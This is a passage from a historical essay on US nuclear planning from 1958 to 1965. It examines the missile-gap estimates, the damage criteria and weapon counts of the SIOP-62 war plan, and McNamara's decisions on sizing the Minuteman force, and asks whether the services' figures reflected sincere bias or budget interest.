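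The insurance argument had two weaknesses. First, it treated Soviet plans as fixed. Garthoff points out that the weapons the United States bought in response to an estimate could lead the Soviet Union to build more, so an overestimate could increase the threat it described. Second, analysts had to guess what Soviet planners wanted. They calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to destroy American targets, but they did not know how much damage its planners would demand, so they used American criteria. They could therefore attribute demanding American standards, like those in SAC's planning, to the Soviet Union.

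Soviet deception made matters worse. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association, he told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than American belief in Soviet power.

### Did the estimates follow the budgets?

The order of the estimates broadly matches the services' interests. The Air Force operated the bombers and the land-based ICBMs, so it had the most to gain from a large Soviet missile force, and it gave the highest figures. The Army was losing money to the Air Force and gave some of the lowest.

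Other agencies fit the pattern less well. The State Department had no weapons to buy, yet its figures were nearly as high as the Air Force's. The Navy could gain from either a low or a high estimate. A low estimate weakened the Air Force's case for more missiles, but a high one would have helped the Navy sell Polaris, because submarines at sea would survive a missile attack that destroyed bomber bases.

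The CIA did not buy missiles, but it also badly overestimated the number of Soviet launchers. Its August 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 146 launchers too high, while the Air Force's was 196 too high. About three-quarters of the Air Force's error was therefore common to both agencies, and budget interest more naturally explains the remaining quarter than the shared error. However, the CIA was not wholly independent, because the military intelligence services had supplied the basis for estimates of Soviet forces for most of the 1950s.

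The agencies' record on other Soviet forces is also mixed. Between 1955 and 1957 the Air Force projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150, apart from about 50 that it used as tankers. The agencies underestimated other forces. They expected the Soviet medium bomber force to level off at about 700 aircraft, but by 1960 it had more than twice that many. In 1960 they expected 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, which could reach Europe but not the United States, and the total eventually reached 709. In the early 1950s they put Soviet military manpower at no more than 4.5 million when it was nearly 6 million, although the US Army would have benefited from a higher figure.

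A general habit of exaggerating to win funding would not have produced these underestimates. Garthoff attributes the errors about bombers and missiles largely to analysts' tendency to assume that Soviet planners shared American priorities. American analysts cared most about intercontinental weapons, so they expected too many of them and too few weapons aimed at Europe. An honest analyst could easily make this mistake, though it also served the Air Force's interests.

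### What changed when the photographs arrived

The agencies' reactions to the photographs are more revealing than their original estimates. In June 1961 the State Department put the current Soviet force at 75 to 125 launchers, close to the Air Force's figure of at least 120. The department's intelligence chief believed at the time that the Soviet programme was moving faster than the joint estimate implied. His office dropped the higher figure once the new evidence came in, and by September the department had accepted a joint estimate of 10 to 25.

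The Air Force also lowered its estimate of the current force, to about 50, and cut its forecast for mid-1963 from 550 to 250. But its cut to the current figure was proportionally smaller than the others', so its estimate went from 1.6 times the midpoint of the joint range in June to nearly three times the midpoint in September. It still described the Soviet ICBMs as a "serious threat" to American nuclear forces based in the United States, whereas the September estimate called that threat limited.

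The Air Force had also reasoned in a way that made its view hard to disprove. In June its intelligence chief attributed the lack of evidence to Soviet secrecy. He named six areas with reasonably good evidence of deployment and about 20 more that he was investigating. If some of these turned out to be mistakes, he wrote, "undoubtedly others will be identified to replace them". The photographs showed no ICBM complexes in many of the areas analysts had suspected. But two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places nobody had listed in June, which gave his general point some support.

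According to Stoertz, Air Force and SAC intelligence officers continued the dispute, maintaining that a launch site could look like anything and that the Soviet Union might have hidden hundreds. The photographs had shown that sites in the field closely resembled those at the test range, which made this claim increasingly hard to believe. Stoertz thought a few officers may still have held this view at the time of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962.

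### General Power and the railway spurs

George Rathjens, a scientist on Eisenhower's White House staff, saw how General Thomas Power, the commander of SAC, used the photographs. Rathjens recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986* that he was on a committee reviewing the country's strategic weapons, which visited SAC's headquarters when satellite photographs were just beginning to arrive. Power wanted the committee to support the B-70, a proposed supersonic bomber that was competing with missiles for money.

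Only two members of the committee had clearance to see the photographs. Power cleared the rest on his own authority, and Rathjens later heard that Power had received a mild reprimand for it. Power pointed to railway spurs and roads in remote areas and said that each was going to be a missile site. The committee asked how he knew. As Rathjens remembered it, Power "just believed" it and thought that he had to be prepared.

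The railway spurs were relevant evidence because the Soviet ICBM was so heavy that analysts expected every launch site to need a spur. But the Soviet Union moved most of its heavy goods by rail and had spurs for many other purposes, so a spur alone was weak evidence that a launch site would follow. The doubt also helped Power's case. The Air Force was promoting the B-70 as an aircraft that could find new targets in flight, and this ability would be most valuable if the United States did not know where the Soviet missiles were.

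This is one man's memory after about 25 years, and Rathjens was not neutral. He favoured a much smaller nuclear force and thought the United States was developing more weapons than it needed. Still, his account is not especially hostile to Power. A general knowingly inventing missile sites would have had good reason to keep the photographs from a sceptical committee, but Power broke the rules to show them. Rathjens also admitted that until mid-1959 he had thought the warnings of a missile gap might be right. He changed his mind as more photographs came in.

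### Sincere bias and deliberate inflation

Stoertz knew some of the Air Force officers and was fairly sure that most of them believed their figures. He thought they were convinced, as professionals, that a large country would sensibly build a large intercontinental force, and that they held on to their first estimate for too long. The Arms Control Association notes that the Air Force benefited from the inflated estimates, but finds it difficult to reach firm conclusions about motives.

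An institution's interests can affect its estimates even if everyone in it is honest. Officers who had spent their careers in long-range bombing would naturally think it decisive, and so expect Soviet officers to want as much of that capability as possible. They would then examine a low estimate of Soviet forces more critically than a high one. The service would end up asking for more weapons even if no one had thought about the budget.

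Suppose two generals each tell the defence secretary that the Soviets have 120 launchers, and ask for the same number of American missiles to match them. The first privately believes there are 50 and has added 70 to improve his chances with Congress, while the second believes the figure he reports. Different measures would correct the two estimates. An audit might catch the first general, because the lower figure exists in his files or in his conversations with his staff, and the threat of dismissal might deter him. An audit of the second would find no lower figure, and threatening him would mainly lead other officers to withhold unwelcome opinions. Someone without his background should work through the same evidence, and he should have to say beforehand what would change his mind.

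In 1960 the government tried something similar on a different question, the size of the Soviet armed forces. Khrushchev announced that January that they had 3,624,000 men, while the latest American estimate was 4,325,000. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, ordered a new study. Each American service counted the men in the corresponding Soviet service, and their combined total was even higher than the earlier estimate. CIA analysts then pressed the services to justify their figures in detail, and Garthoff reports that in many cases they could not. Without anyone having to prove that an officer had lied, the services eventually agreed that Khrushchev's number was substantially correct.

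Outside review could not have settled the missile question in the same way. The CIA had its own analysts and did not buy missiles, yet in August 1960 it still expected 150 Soviet launchers when the actual number would be four. Its estimate came close to the truth only after satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to show that most suspected sites did not exist.

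## The first unified nuclear war plan, 1960

SIOP-62, the war plan for fiscal year 1962, was the first to combine the nuclear forces of every American command in one attack. A staff in Omaha wrote it in about four months, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the defence secretary approved it on 2 December 1960. Enough documents are now public to trace the instructions from the president down to the officers who assigned weapons to targets.

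Before the unified plan, each major command planned its own strikes. By March 1960 SAC was due to hit only about half of the firmly scheduled American targets, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy. Commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific had the other half, and several of them often planned to strike the same place. They held conferences to sort out the overlaps, but Gerry Miller, a naval officer who worked on nuclear operations for the Joint Chiefs, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (1986) that these changed very little.

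The Navy and SAC also quarrelled over command of the Polaris submarines. Miller often heard SAC's General Power argue for a single strategic command, which the Navy saw as an attempt to take control of its submarines. Thomas Gates, the defence secretary, settled the dispute on 16 August 1960. U.S. Strategic Command, which later took over the planning work, describes his decision as a compromise. The JSTPS would write the war plan but command no forces, and Power would direct the staff with a Navy vice admiral as his deputy. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had taken his objections to Eisenhower and lost. SAC expected five or six naval officers in Omaha, but Burke sent about 25 on the first plane.

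### From Eisenhower's question to the planners' orders

In November 1958 Eisenhower heard a report from the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret body that estimated the results of nuclear war for the National Security Council. The report described an American attack that killed 71 million people at once and 196 million within a month. According to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014), Eisenhower thought this was about the right amount of destruction, but he saw no need for "100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union". He asked which kind of retaliation would best deter a Soviet attack. General Hickey and the subcommittee's staff answered in Study 2009, dated 30 October 1959.

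Hickey's staff compared attacks on military targets, on cities and industry, and on an "optimum mix" of both. They found shortcomings in the first two options but no major ones in the mix. A successful attack on the mix would destroy most of the enemy's means of delivering nuclear weapons, paralyse its war industries, and cause casualties of more than 35 per cent in the Soviet Union and 15 per cent in China. The United States could then "prevail", which official policy defined as surviving as a nation while its enemies lost the will and ability to fight. The staff warned that national survival might become doubtful once the Soviet Union had a large missile force.

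Two percentages in the study shaped all the planning under it. The first, the assurance of delivery, was the chance that a weapon would reach the bomb release line, where it could be dropped on its target. Hickey's staff used a range of 75 to 90 per cent. The second was a 90 per cent probability of doing the specified damage. The staff reasoned that a target for which a lower figure would do might not be worth attacking at all. George Rathjens, the White House scientist who had seen Power's photographs of railway spurs, disagreed, arguing in his interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that it hardly matters for deterrence whether the chance of destroying a given target is 50, 80 or 90 per cent.

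Eisenhower approved the optimum mix on 12 February 1960, with a minimum delivery assurance of 75 per cent, the bottom of Hickey's range. In August the Joint Chiefs turned this into guidance, instructing planners to destroy or neutralize the enemy's long-range nuclear forces and its main military and government control centres, and to attack the major cities to the general level of destruction in Study 2009. The Chiefs asked for a minimum list of targets that would achieve this, and set damage criteria and limits on fallout over friendly countries.

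The staff in Omaha then wrote its own ground rules. Planners were to use only as many weapons as the desired destruction required, and to calculate that number from realistic probabilities, according to the minutes of a 14 September meeting that the Joint Chiefs' secretaries, Blouin and Ingelido, circulated in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*. The planners began with more than 80,000 potential targets in an intelligence catalogue called the Bombing Encyclopedia and kept 3,729. They scored each by importance, placed the aim points to destroy as much as possible in each area, and assigned the most important aim points to the forces most likely to survive and reach their targets.

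### What the plan contained

Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's White House staff, summarized the finished plan, SIOP-62, in an annex to *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a paper that proposed a much smaller alternative. By his account, SIOP-62 assigned 3,423 weapons on 2,258 aircraft and missiles to 1,077 aim points, an average of just over three per aim point. If there was time to launch only the alert force, which could leave within minutes, 1,447 weapons would go to 480 aim points.

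Censors deleted the total explosive power from Kaysen's paper. A later account puts it at 7,800 megatons, an average of 2.3 megatons a weapon. That account is excerpted below *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), an article on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. Rathjens remembered a higher average of about three megatons, which would make the total roughly 10,000.

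The planners expected the full force to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population and the alert force 37 per cent, counting only deaths in the first 72 hours. The alert force alone would therefore have exceeded Study 2009's figure of 35 per cent. In China, only the full force would have reached the study's figure of 15 per cent.

Published counts of targets and aim points vary widely. Burr's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007), which accompanied the declassified histories of the first two plans, gives further figures.

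| What is counted | Number | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Installations on the full list | 3,729 | Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kaysen |
| Installations on the minimum list | 2,220, plus 835 air defence sites | Kaysen |
| Aim points, full force | 1,043 | Burr |
| | 1,060 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| | 1,077 | Kaysen |
| Aim points, alert force | 480 | Kaysen |
| | 725 | Unredacted |
| Weapons, full force | 3,267 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
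| | 3,423 | Kaysen |
| Weapons, alert force | 1,447 | Kaysen |
| | 1,685 | Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| | 1,706 | Unredacted |

Target counts vary mostly because some historians count installations and others count aim points. As in SAC's earlier studies, one aim point could cover several neighbouring installations, a group the planners called a "target island". Each aim point covered about three and a half installations on average, so the plan had 3,729 targets if installations are counted and about 1,000 if aim points are.

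The counts may also differ because the staff kept amending the plan as forces and intelligence changed. That could easily account for the difference between 1,043 and 1,077. Burr also mentions an earlier count of about 1,700 aim points from the autumn of 1960, when the staff was still drafting the plan. The gap between 480 and 725 aim points for the alert force looks too large to come from routine amendments and has no obvious explanation.

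On any of these counts, SIOP-62 used less than a sixth of the warheads the United States owned in 1961. Even if half of its 3,423 weapons were unnecessary for the goals in the guidance, the excess would directly account for only about 1,700 warheads. Its larger effect would have been indirect, by shaping how many weapons people in Washington considered normal for one target.

### How damage expectancy sets the number of weapons

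According to Miller, damage expectancy depended first on whether the aircraft, missile or submarine survived until launch, and then on whether the weapon left the launcher. He recalled that the chance of a successful launch alone ranged from 95 per cent for some systems to 30 per cent for others.

Let *p* be the probability that one weapon gets through every step and destroys the target. If weapons fail independently, the number needed to reach a damage expectancy *D* is

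*n* = ln(1 − *D*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up to a whole number.

With *p* = 0.6, the formula gives 2.5 for a damage expectancy of 90 per cent, so the planner needs three weapons per aim point. For 97 per cent it gives 3.8, so the planner needs four. Over 1,000 aim points, going from three weapons to four requires 1,000 more weapons and destroys about 38 more targets. Going from one weapon to two also requires 1,000 more weapons, but destroys 240 more targets.

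A delivery probability of 0.6 is close to what the planners in Omaha used. Kaysen gives the average as 63.1 per cent for all-weather aircraft, 52.3 per cent for missiles, 35.5 per cent for other aircraft, and 56.8 per cent for all weapons combined.

When Rathjens visited Omaha, he looked through an atlas for a Soviet city that resembled Hiroshima and asked what the plan assigned to it. The answer was one weapon of about four megatons, some 300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, with three backups of over a megaton each. The formula requires four weapons for 97 per cent at *p* = 0.6, and an average of 2.4 of them would arrive. But the standard alone does not explain why the backups for a city that size were so large.

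### Orders that SAC had helped to shape

Eisenhower sent his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, to Omaha to examine the planners' methods. In November 1960, Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the staff was following its directives from the Joint Chiefs, which rested on the president's own approval of Study 2009. He thought the plan was the best anyone could expect under the circumstances and should take effect.

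This is good evidence of faithful service, because Kistiakowsky was critical of the plan and had good reason to report any disobedience he found. The Strategic Air Command's own *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) records that he thought the plan's cautious damage criteria might lead to overkill and large force requirements, and that he asked why the follow-on forces had to join the first strike when the alert force would do so much damage by itself.

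However, Kistiakowsky also found that Study 2009, the source of the directives, had closely followed two earlier SAC war plans, ALPHA and BRAVO, in choosing targets and setting levels of damage. He therefore considered SIOP-62 a refinement and expansion of SAC's plans rather than a new approach. The criteria behind SAC's bomb requirements in the 1950s had reached the president through Hickey's study and then returned to SAC as orders.

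SAC did not quite write its own instructions, which would have let it obey them fully and still get what it wanted; Hickey was an Army general and had recommended a smaller target list than SAC's. Eisenhower could also compare Hickey's study with the Navy's far smaller list of 232 targets. But he does not seem to have had any official study of what deterrence would require if 90 per cent was the wrong standard.

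Miller, who went to Omaha as the Navy's representative, attributed the plan's scale to the guidance. He answered Kistiakowsky and Rathjens that if they thought the plan was massive overkill, they should have persuaded the president to change it. He considered SAC's mathematics sound and its targeting far more professional than that of the other services. He also recalled that a committee with members from every service and major command had agreed on each weapon's reliability figures, which would have made it harder for SAC to pad them.

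His memory of the guidance is less reliable. He said it put the destruction of cities and industry first, but the Joint Chiefs' briefing listed enemy nuclear forces first and counted about 800 of some 1,000 aim points as military. He also said the guidance was still the same document in 1973, although SAC's history describes substantially different guidance in October 1961.

Kaysen complained that the planners had also made no allowance for American bases destroyed in a Soviet attack, though doing so would have justified more weapons. If half the weapons had been lost with their bases, the average chance of delivery would have fallen from 57 to 28 per cent, and a 75 per cent assurance of delivery would have taken five weapons instead of two. A staff trying only to increase its requirements would probably have included this allowance. But leaving it out suited SAC, because it would have counted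 heavily against bombers on open airfields and hardly at all against submarines at sea.

### Where Omaha went further than it had to

The best documented departure from what Eisenhower approved was in the assurance of delivery. He had approved a minimum of 75 per cent, and SIOP-62 averaged 85 per cent according to SAC's history, or 87 per cent according to Kaysen.

This gap is weaker evidence of excess than it looks. The 75 per cent figure was a minimum for each aim point, so the average was bound to be higher. At Kaysen's figure of 56.8 per cent for a typical weapon, one weapon falls short of the minimum and two give 81 per cent, or 86 per cent if both come from all-weather aircraft. A planner who assigned the fewest weapons that met the rule could therefore have produced an average in the eighties.

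The number of weapons is harder to explain. Two for each of the 1,077 aim points would have come to 2,154, about 1,270 fewer than the plan contained. Spread evenly, all 3,423 weapons would have given an average assurance of about 93 per cent. Since the average was only 87 per cent, the planners probably concentrated weapons on favoured targets, where each extra weapon added little assurance. This fits a Joint Chiefs report of June 1961, described by Unredacted, according to which the plan required 95 per cent assurance for targets that directly threatened the United States. Rosenberg's evidence suggests that the planners sought as much as 97 per cent for the first 200 aim points.

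A loyal planner could justify such high figures, because bombers from a surviving Soviet base might destroy several American cities. But the Chiefs estimated in June 1961 that an American first strike would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet long-range attack forces. By September they doubted that aiming more weapons at military targets would significantly weaken the Soviet strike.

Rathjens remembered the same habit with damage levels. He thought the Pentagon's guidance called for about 90 per cent, and that the staff in Omaha treated this as a minimum and aimed for 97. He called this a vague recollection, and had first said that the guidance came from within Omaha. When an interviewer put a similar claim to Miller, he replied that it might have been true before the autumn of 1960, but that everyone worked from the same criteria afterwards. The two accounts are compatible if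 the staff shared one set of criteria and regularly exceeded them.

The wording may have encouraged this. The Joint Chiefs described Eisenhower's 75 per cent as the chance of getting a weapon to the release line, while Kaysen described it as the chance of inflicting severe damage, which is harder to achieve. Hickey's 90 per cent is also ambiguous. If it applied only to weapons that had arrived, a 75 per cent chance of arrival meant an overall chance of about 68 per cent. At *p* = 0.6, two weapons would meet that standard, but an officer who read the 90 per cent as the overall requirement would have assigned three.

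Kistiakowsky also found that so many steps in the calculations depended on judgement that computers were of very secondary importance, although the briefers in Omaha had stressed their objective procedures and extensive use of computers. He warned that this reliance on judgement could distort later planning for a force reduced by surprise attack. If the staff matched weapons to targets inefficiently, the plan would fall short and produce false "evidence" that the country had too few weapons. SAC would benefit from this even if nobody intended it.

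Power's conduct in 1961 suggests self-interest more strongly. The Army, the Navy and the commanders in the Atlantic and Pacific objected to the level of damage in SIOP-62 and wanted planners to count fire and radiation as well as blast. The Atlantic commander's representative also wanted a smaller target list and a reserve force. Power agreed to review some of the planning factors, but between February and July he repeatedly told the Joint Chiefs that the existing guidance was good enough for the next plan. He had a practical reason, since his staff had rushed the first plan and did not want to wait for new instructions and then have to rush the second.

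Power also ended an independent check on the plan. He had ordered war games of SIOP-62 in December 1960. In August 1961 he received the results of a separate Navy war game and considered its conclusions invalid. He complained that civilian organizations without the usual access had taken part and might have compromised the plan, though the Navy was confident they had not. Power then stopped his own staff's hand-played games, had the information from them destroyed, and asked the Joint Chiefs to have other commands stop any games involving SAC's forces.

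The Joint Chiefs partly sided with Power. They barred civilian contractors from future war games of current plans, but refused to stop commanders from testing the parts that concerned them. Power's worry about secrecy may have been genuine, but his view of security helped SAC both in this dispute and earlier, when he applied the rules much less strictly and showed satellite photographs to a committee whose support he wanted for the B-70 bomber.

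Miller remembered another exercise, in spring 1961, that set three Polaris submarines against a Soviet threat devised by SAC's intelligence officers. The Soviet force included nine groups of surface warships, attack submarines that hunted other submarines as well as American ones did, and about 1,000 fishing trawlers, many of them also equipped to hunt submarines. Such a threat would have made Polaris, the Navy's most survivable weapon, look vulnerable.

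### What the Navy stood to gain

Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the planning staff from 1961 to 1963, made the bluntest accusation. In a 1980 interview quoted by Burr, he said that SAC's officers were never satisfied with killing a target once. He said overkill had built up SAC's prestige and "it created the need for more forces, for a larger budget".

Johnson had worked with these officers every day, but he arrived after they had written SIOP-62, and he was speaking as a retired admiral about a rival service. Miller was candid about what the Navy wanted in those years. He said that the money was in nuclear warfare and that a service without a role in it was not going to be in the budget. The Navy also favoured the "finite deterrence" proposals of 1960 and 1961, which the National Security Archive describes as involving significantly smaller and differently structured strategic forces.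 The Navy's submarines could cover a short target list, and lower damage standards would have strengthened its case.

The Navy was also behind Kistiakowsky's visit to Omaha. According to Rathjens, Burke feared that the Air Force would use the plan to strengthen its position, so he arranged the trip through Kistiakowsky and the president's naval aide. Rathjens already preferred a small deterrent force. The Navy, the White House scientists and the retired admirals are therefore less independent as witnesses than they appear.

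Some of the evidence does not depend on them. The average of 85 per cent and the account of the cancelled war games come from SAC's own historians, and the weapon totals come from the Joint Chiefs and the White House. Miller's testimony is also useful because he defended SAC's methods against critics from his own service, yet had no doubt that the United States could have done the job with far fewer than 3,500 weapons. Johnson's claim about motive has much less support. The other evidence shows that the planners in Omaha favoured high levels of destruction and that this helped SAC, but an officer who sincerely feared leaving one Soviet bomber base intact would have made many of the same choices.

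### Why Eisenhower let the plan stand

Rathjens recalled that Eisenhower was visibly upset by the report from Omaha and expressed reservations about Power. Rathjens expected SAC to have a new commander within a week, and was astonished when nothing happened. Looking back, he pointed out that Eisenhower was near the end of his term, but thought the president was unwilling to relieve Power mainly because of his temperament.

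The written advice gave Eisenhower little reason to dismiss anyone. Kistiakowsky had told him that the planners were following orders, and had advised him to let the plan take effect and have the guidance and procedures reviewed before the next one. Rejecting SIOP-62 would also have meant returning to the uncoordinated plans it was about to replace, with only weeks left before a new president took office.

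Eisenhower would also have had to reverse himself, because he had approved the optimum mix nine months earlier and had sent the Joint Chiefs the study containing the high damage standard as a basis for planning. He may not have realized how many weapons that standard would require until Kistiakowsky's team told him. Miller doubted that he ever saw the plan in detail. But for two years he had voiced alarm about the size of the stockpile and the level of destruction without setting a firm limit, and he did the same here. Gates asked the Joint Chiefs to keep refining the plan, and the administration left the rest to its successor.

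This makes it hard to blame the excess in SIOP-62 on slack alone. While the staff was drafting the plan, only a few people outside Omaha could have noticed how far it exceeded the minimum. But by the end of November the president had sent his own experts, heard their criticisms and kept both the plan and its director. Dismissing Power, who liked the guidance, would have left it in force. The Kennedy administration pressed for a more flexible and less destructive plan and obtained new guidance in October 1961. According to Burr, the new guidance still required a 90 per cent expectancy of severe damage to bomber bases, missile sites and other nuclear installations.

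## Damage limitation and the size of the missile force, 1961–1965

Robert McNamara made damage limitation a reason for buying missiles in his first year as defence secretary, but had largely stopped treating it as one by the end of 1964. During those years he also worked out how many Minuteman missiles to buy. Minuteman, the Air Force's new ICBM, cost less than earlier types and sat in a protected underground silo. Several officials who checked his numbers recorded why they thought the country was buying more than it needed.

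### Where the goal came from

SAC had given Soviet nuclear forces first priority as targets in the 1950s, but it planned to strike Soviet cities in the same attack. *The Illogic of Nuclear Escalation*, by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes an alternative proposed by analysts at the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's think tank. If the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe, the United States would attack only Soviet missile sites, bomber bases and submarine ports. It would keep the rest of its weapons to threaten Soviet cities, which would give Soviet leaders a reason to stop the war.

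Air Force generals at first disliked the strategy of sparing cities, because they thought the whole point of a nuclear bomb was massive damage. They changed their minds because of Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. The Navy was already arguing for a small deterrent force, which its analysts put at 640 missiles in 40 submarines, enough to destroy the 100 largest Soviet cities. Bombers could destroy an airfield without damaging a nearby city, but Polaris was too inaccurate to do so. The strategy therefore needed the Air Force, and RAND's memorandum on it was titled "The Polaris Problem". According to Kaplan, the Navy in turn gave up its case for a small deterrent force when its missiles became accurate enough to hit military targets.

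McNamara had other reasons for liking counterforce. Within days of taking office he heard a briefing on SIOP-62, which appalled him, and he ordered SAC to give the president more limited options. He could also hear RAND's ideas from his own staff. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, a memoir of his career as an Air Force analyst, Glenn Kent (2008) notes that Charles Hitch, who ran McNamara's budgeting system, and Alain Enthoven, who wrote McNamara's papers on nuclear forces, had both come from RAND.

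The Air Force could now loyally serve a goal it had promoted, much as SAC had done with the standards behind SIOP-62. To judge whether this was loyal service or self-interest, we would want to know whether civilian leaders had their own reasons for seeking damage limitation, and whether they had heard from anyone who thought it a waste of money.

McNamara had his own reasons for wanting counterforce, even though the Air Force had promoted it for its own purposes. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, written in September 1961, rejects a force that could destroy Soviet cities but not Soviet weapons, for two reasons. War might begin by accident, in which case destroying Soviet bombers and missiles would save American lives. And the Soviet Union might doubt that the United States would defend its allies if the only possible American response was to destroy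 cities. McNamara also had his own analysts to advise him as he chose between rival theories, whereas Eisenhower had relied on a study that closely followed SAC's plans.

McNamara was slower to see how much damage limitation would cost. Kaplan writes that he realised only after a few years that each new Soviet weapon would require more than one new American weapon. Deborah Shapley, in her McNamara biography *Promise and Power*, finds that the services were using his strategy to justify larger forces just when he had decided the build-up had to stop.

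### A request for 2,600 missiles

The number of Minuteman missiles the Air Force wanted grew quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *ICBM Force Objectives* (February 1958) called for 400 missiles by mid-1964. Eisenhower's administration left office with a goal of 540 by the same date, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII*, a guide to its documents on Kennedy's national security policy. By September 1961 the Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 on railway cars by mid-1967. McNamara recommended 900 in silos and 100 on railway cars.

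The goal of damage limitation made large numbers of missiles easy to justify. McNamara's planners expected 1,350 to 2,200 aim points in the Soviet Union by 1967, and only 200 were cities and industry. The largest group, 400 to 1,100 aim points, consisted of missile silos that the Soviet Union had not yet built. Nobody had evidence that the Soviet Union was protecting even the few ICBM launchers it already had.

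A staff paper in a National Security Archive collection, apparently from the Air Force, shows how a target list became a request for missiles. It began with about 600 known targets that the United States would need to hit quickly and added 60 to 80 for sites that intelligence might have missed. It then allowed 1.67 missiles per target, so that one reliable missile would be available for each. This came to about 1,100 Minutemen. By 1970 the list would grow to about 900 targets, and the requirement to about 1,500 missiles. An honest planner could have done this calculation, but it would have kept producing larger requirements for as long as the Soviet Union kept building.

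The services' advice on what to buy in the next budget is harder to explain as honest calculation. McNamara's memorandum recorded what each of the Joint Chiefs recommended.

| Who recommended it | Minuteman missiles in silos | Polaris missiles |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara | 100 | 96 |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | at most 300 | 96 |
| Army | at most 100 | 96 |
| Navy and Marines | at most 100 | 160 |
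| Air Force | 600 | 0 |
| Joint Chiefs together | 300 | 128 |

The Air Force wanted six times as many Minutemen as McNamara and no Polaris missiles. The Navy wanted more Polaris missiles than anyone else, and no more Minutemen than McNamara did. The Army, which operated neither weapon, agreed with McNamara on both. If sincere disagreement about which missile was better explained these differences, we would expect at least one service to have preferred the other's weapon.

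McNamara's main argument against the larger forces was diminishing returns. The services' combined proposals would have cost about $10 billion more than his over five years, but he thought they would add very little destruction. He calculated what share of each kind of target his force and theirs would destroy in 1967 after a Soviet surprise attack.

| Target | Median case: McNamara's force | Median case: services' force | Pessimistic case: McNamara's force | Pessimistic case: services' force |
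|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban industry | 79% | 79% | 68% | 68% |
| Bomber bases | 94% | 99% | 81% | 99% |
| Unprotected ICBM sites | 82% | 97% | 43% | 97% |
| ICBM silos | 7% | 25% | 1% | 5% |

McNamara was right about cities, since the extra missiles added nothing. His argument was weaker for military targets, which damage limitation depended on destroying. In the pessimistic case, his force would have left more than half of the unprotected missile sites intact, while the services' force would have destroyed nearly all of them. An officer with orders to limit damage and plan for the worst could reasonably have read these figures as a case for the larger force, though McNamara called the pessimistic case relatively improbable. His figures also show that neither force could have destroyed many missiles in silos, so the benefit of the extra missiles would shrink if the Soviet Union moved its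 own into silos.

McNamara also ruled out a force large enough to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. He thought such a force was almost certainly infeasible, because the Soviet Union could defeat it cheaply with submarines and silos, and he feared that it would provoke an arms race. General Curtis LeMay, by then the Air Force chief of staff, disagreed. In *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18*, he argued that the country needed to be able to strike first if it had clear warning of an attack, and that this was "infeasible only if we choose to regard it as such".

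LeMay complained that McNamara had assumed an unrealistic attack and overrated the ability of future Soviet missiles to destroy protected targets. So he did not exaggerate every Soviet threat, but a lower estimate suited him because it would make bombers and silos look safer and submarines less necessary. He also reported that the Joint Chiefs wanted McNamara to remove the sections with war-planning information from the memorandum before sending it to the president. The Chiefs cited secrecy, but removing those sections could have left Kennedy with a list of forces and little means of judging it. The version that reached the White House later that month still contained the target list and the calculations.

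### Why Kennedy and McNamara bought more than they needed

McNamara later told WGBH that he and his deputy needed only three or four weeks in early 1961 to discover that the missile gap favoured the United States. Fear of the gap, which Kennedy had campaigned on, therefore does not explain the size of the programme he approved that autumn.

In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, reported that McNamara's analysis had convinced every adviser who reviewed it that larger forces were unnecessary. But most of them thought McNamara's own proposal exceeded what purely military reasons could justify, and that his analysis suggested a smaller force would do. The 29 Polaris submarines already on order, for example, could threaten about 150 Soviet cities, and Taylor asked whether deterrence required 41 submarines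 and 200 cities. He warned that even limiting the force to McNamara's numbers might require a major effort to change a widespread public belief that security depended on ever more missiles and airpower. The Budget Bureau and Carl Kaysen, the White House economist who had criticised SIOP-62, pressed for cuts but failed to get them.

By 1963 McNamara was using a different argument to defend a goal of 1,200 Minutemen by 1969. Kaysen compared three years of McNamara's memoranda in an October 1963 note to McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, which the State Department later published. McNamara had justified the missiles by counterforce in 1961, then emphasised limiting damage in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. The planned total, counting Polaris and the older ICBMs, stayed at roughly 2,000 throughout, although the estimated number of high-urgency Soviet targets fell from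 1,225 to 750. Kaysen suspected that Enthoven would respond to his criticism by changing the rationale again without changing the figures.

He suggested that McNamara thought these numbers were the minimum the services would accept. Kaysen himself believed that 950 Minutemen would do nearly as well as 1,200. He did not press the point, partly because the immediate saving was small and partly to avoid giving "Goldwaterism" a target. Senator Barry Goldwater, a critic of the administration's defence policy, became the Republican candidate for president the following year.

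Kermit Gordon, the budget director, took the argument further after Kennedy's death. McNamara now defined assured destruction as killing 30 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of the country's industry after a Soviet attack. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* included McNamara's own estimates of what different Minuteman forces, together with the other strategic weapons, would achieve in 1969.

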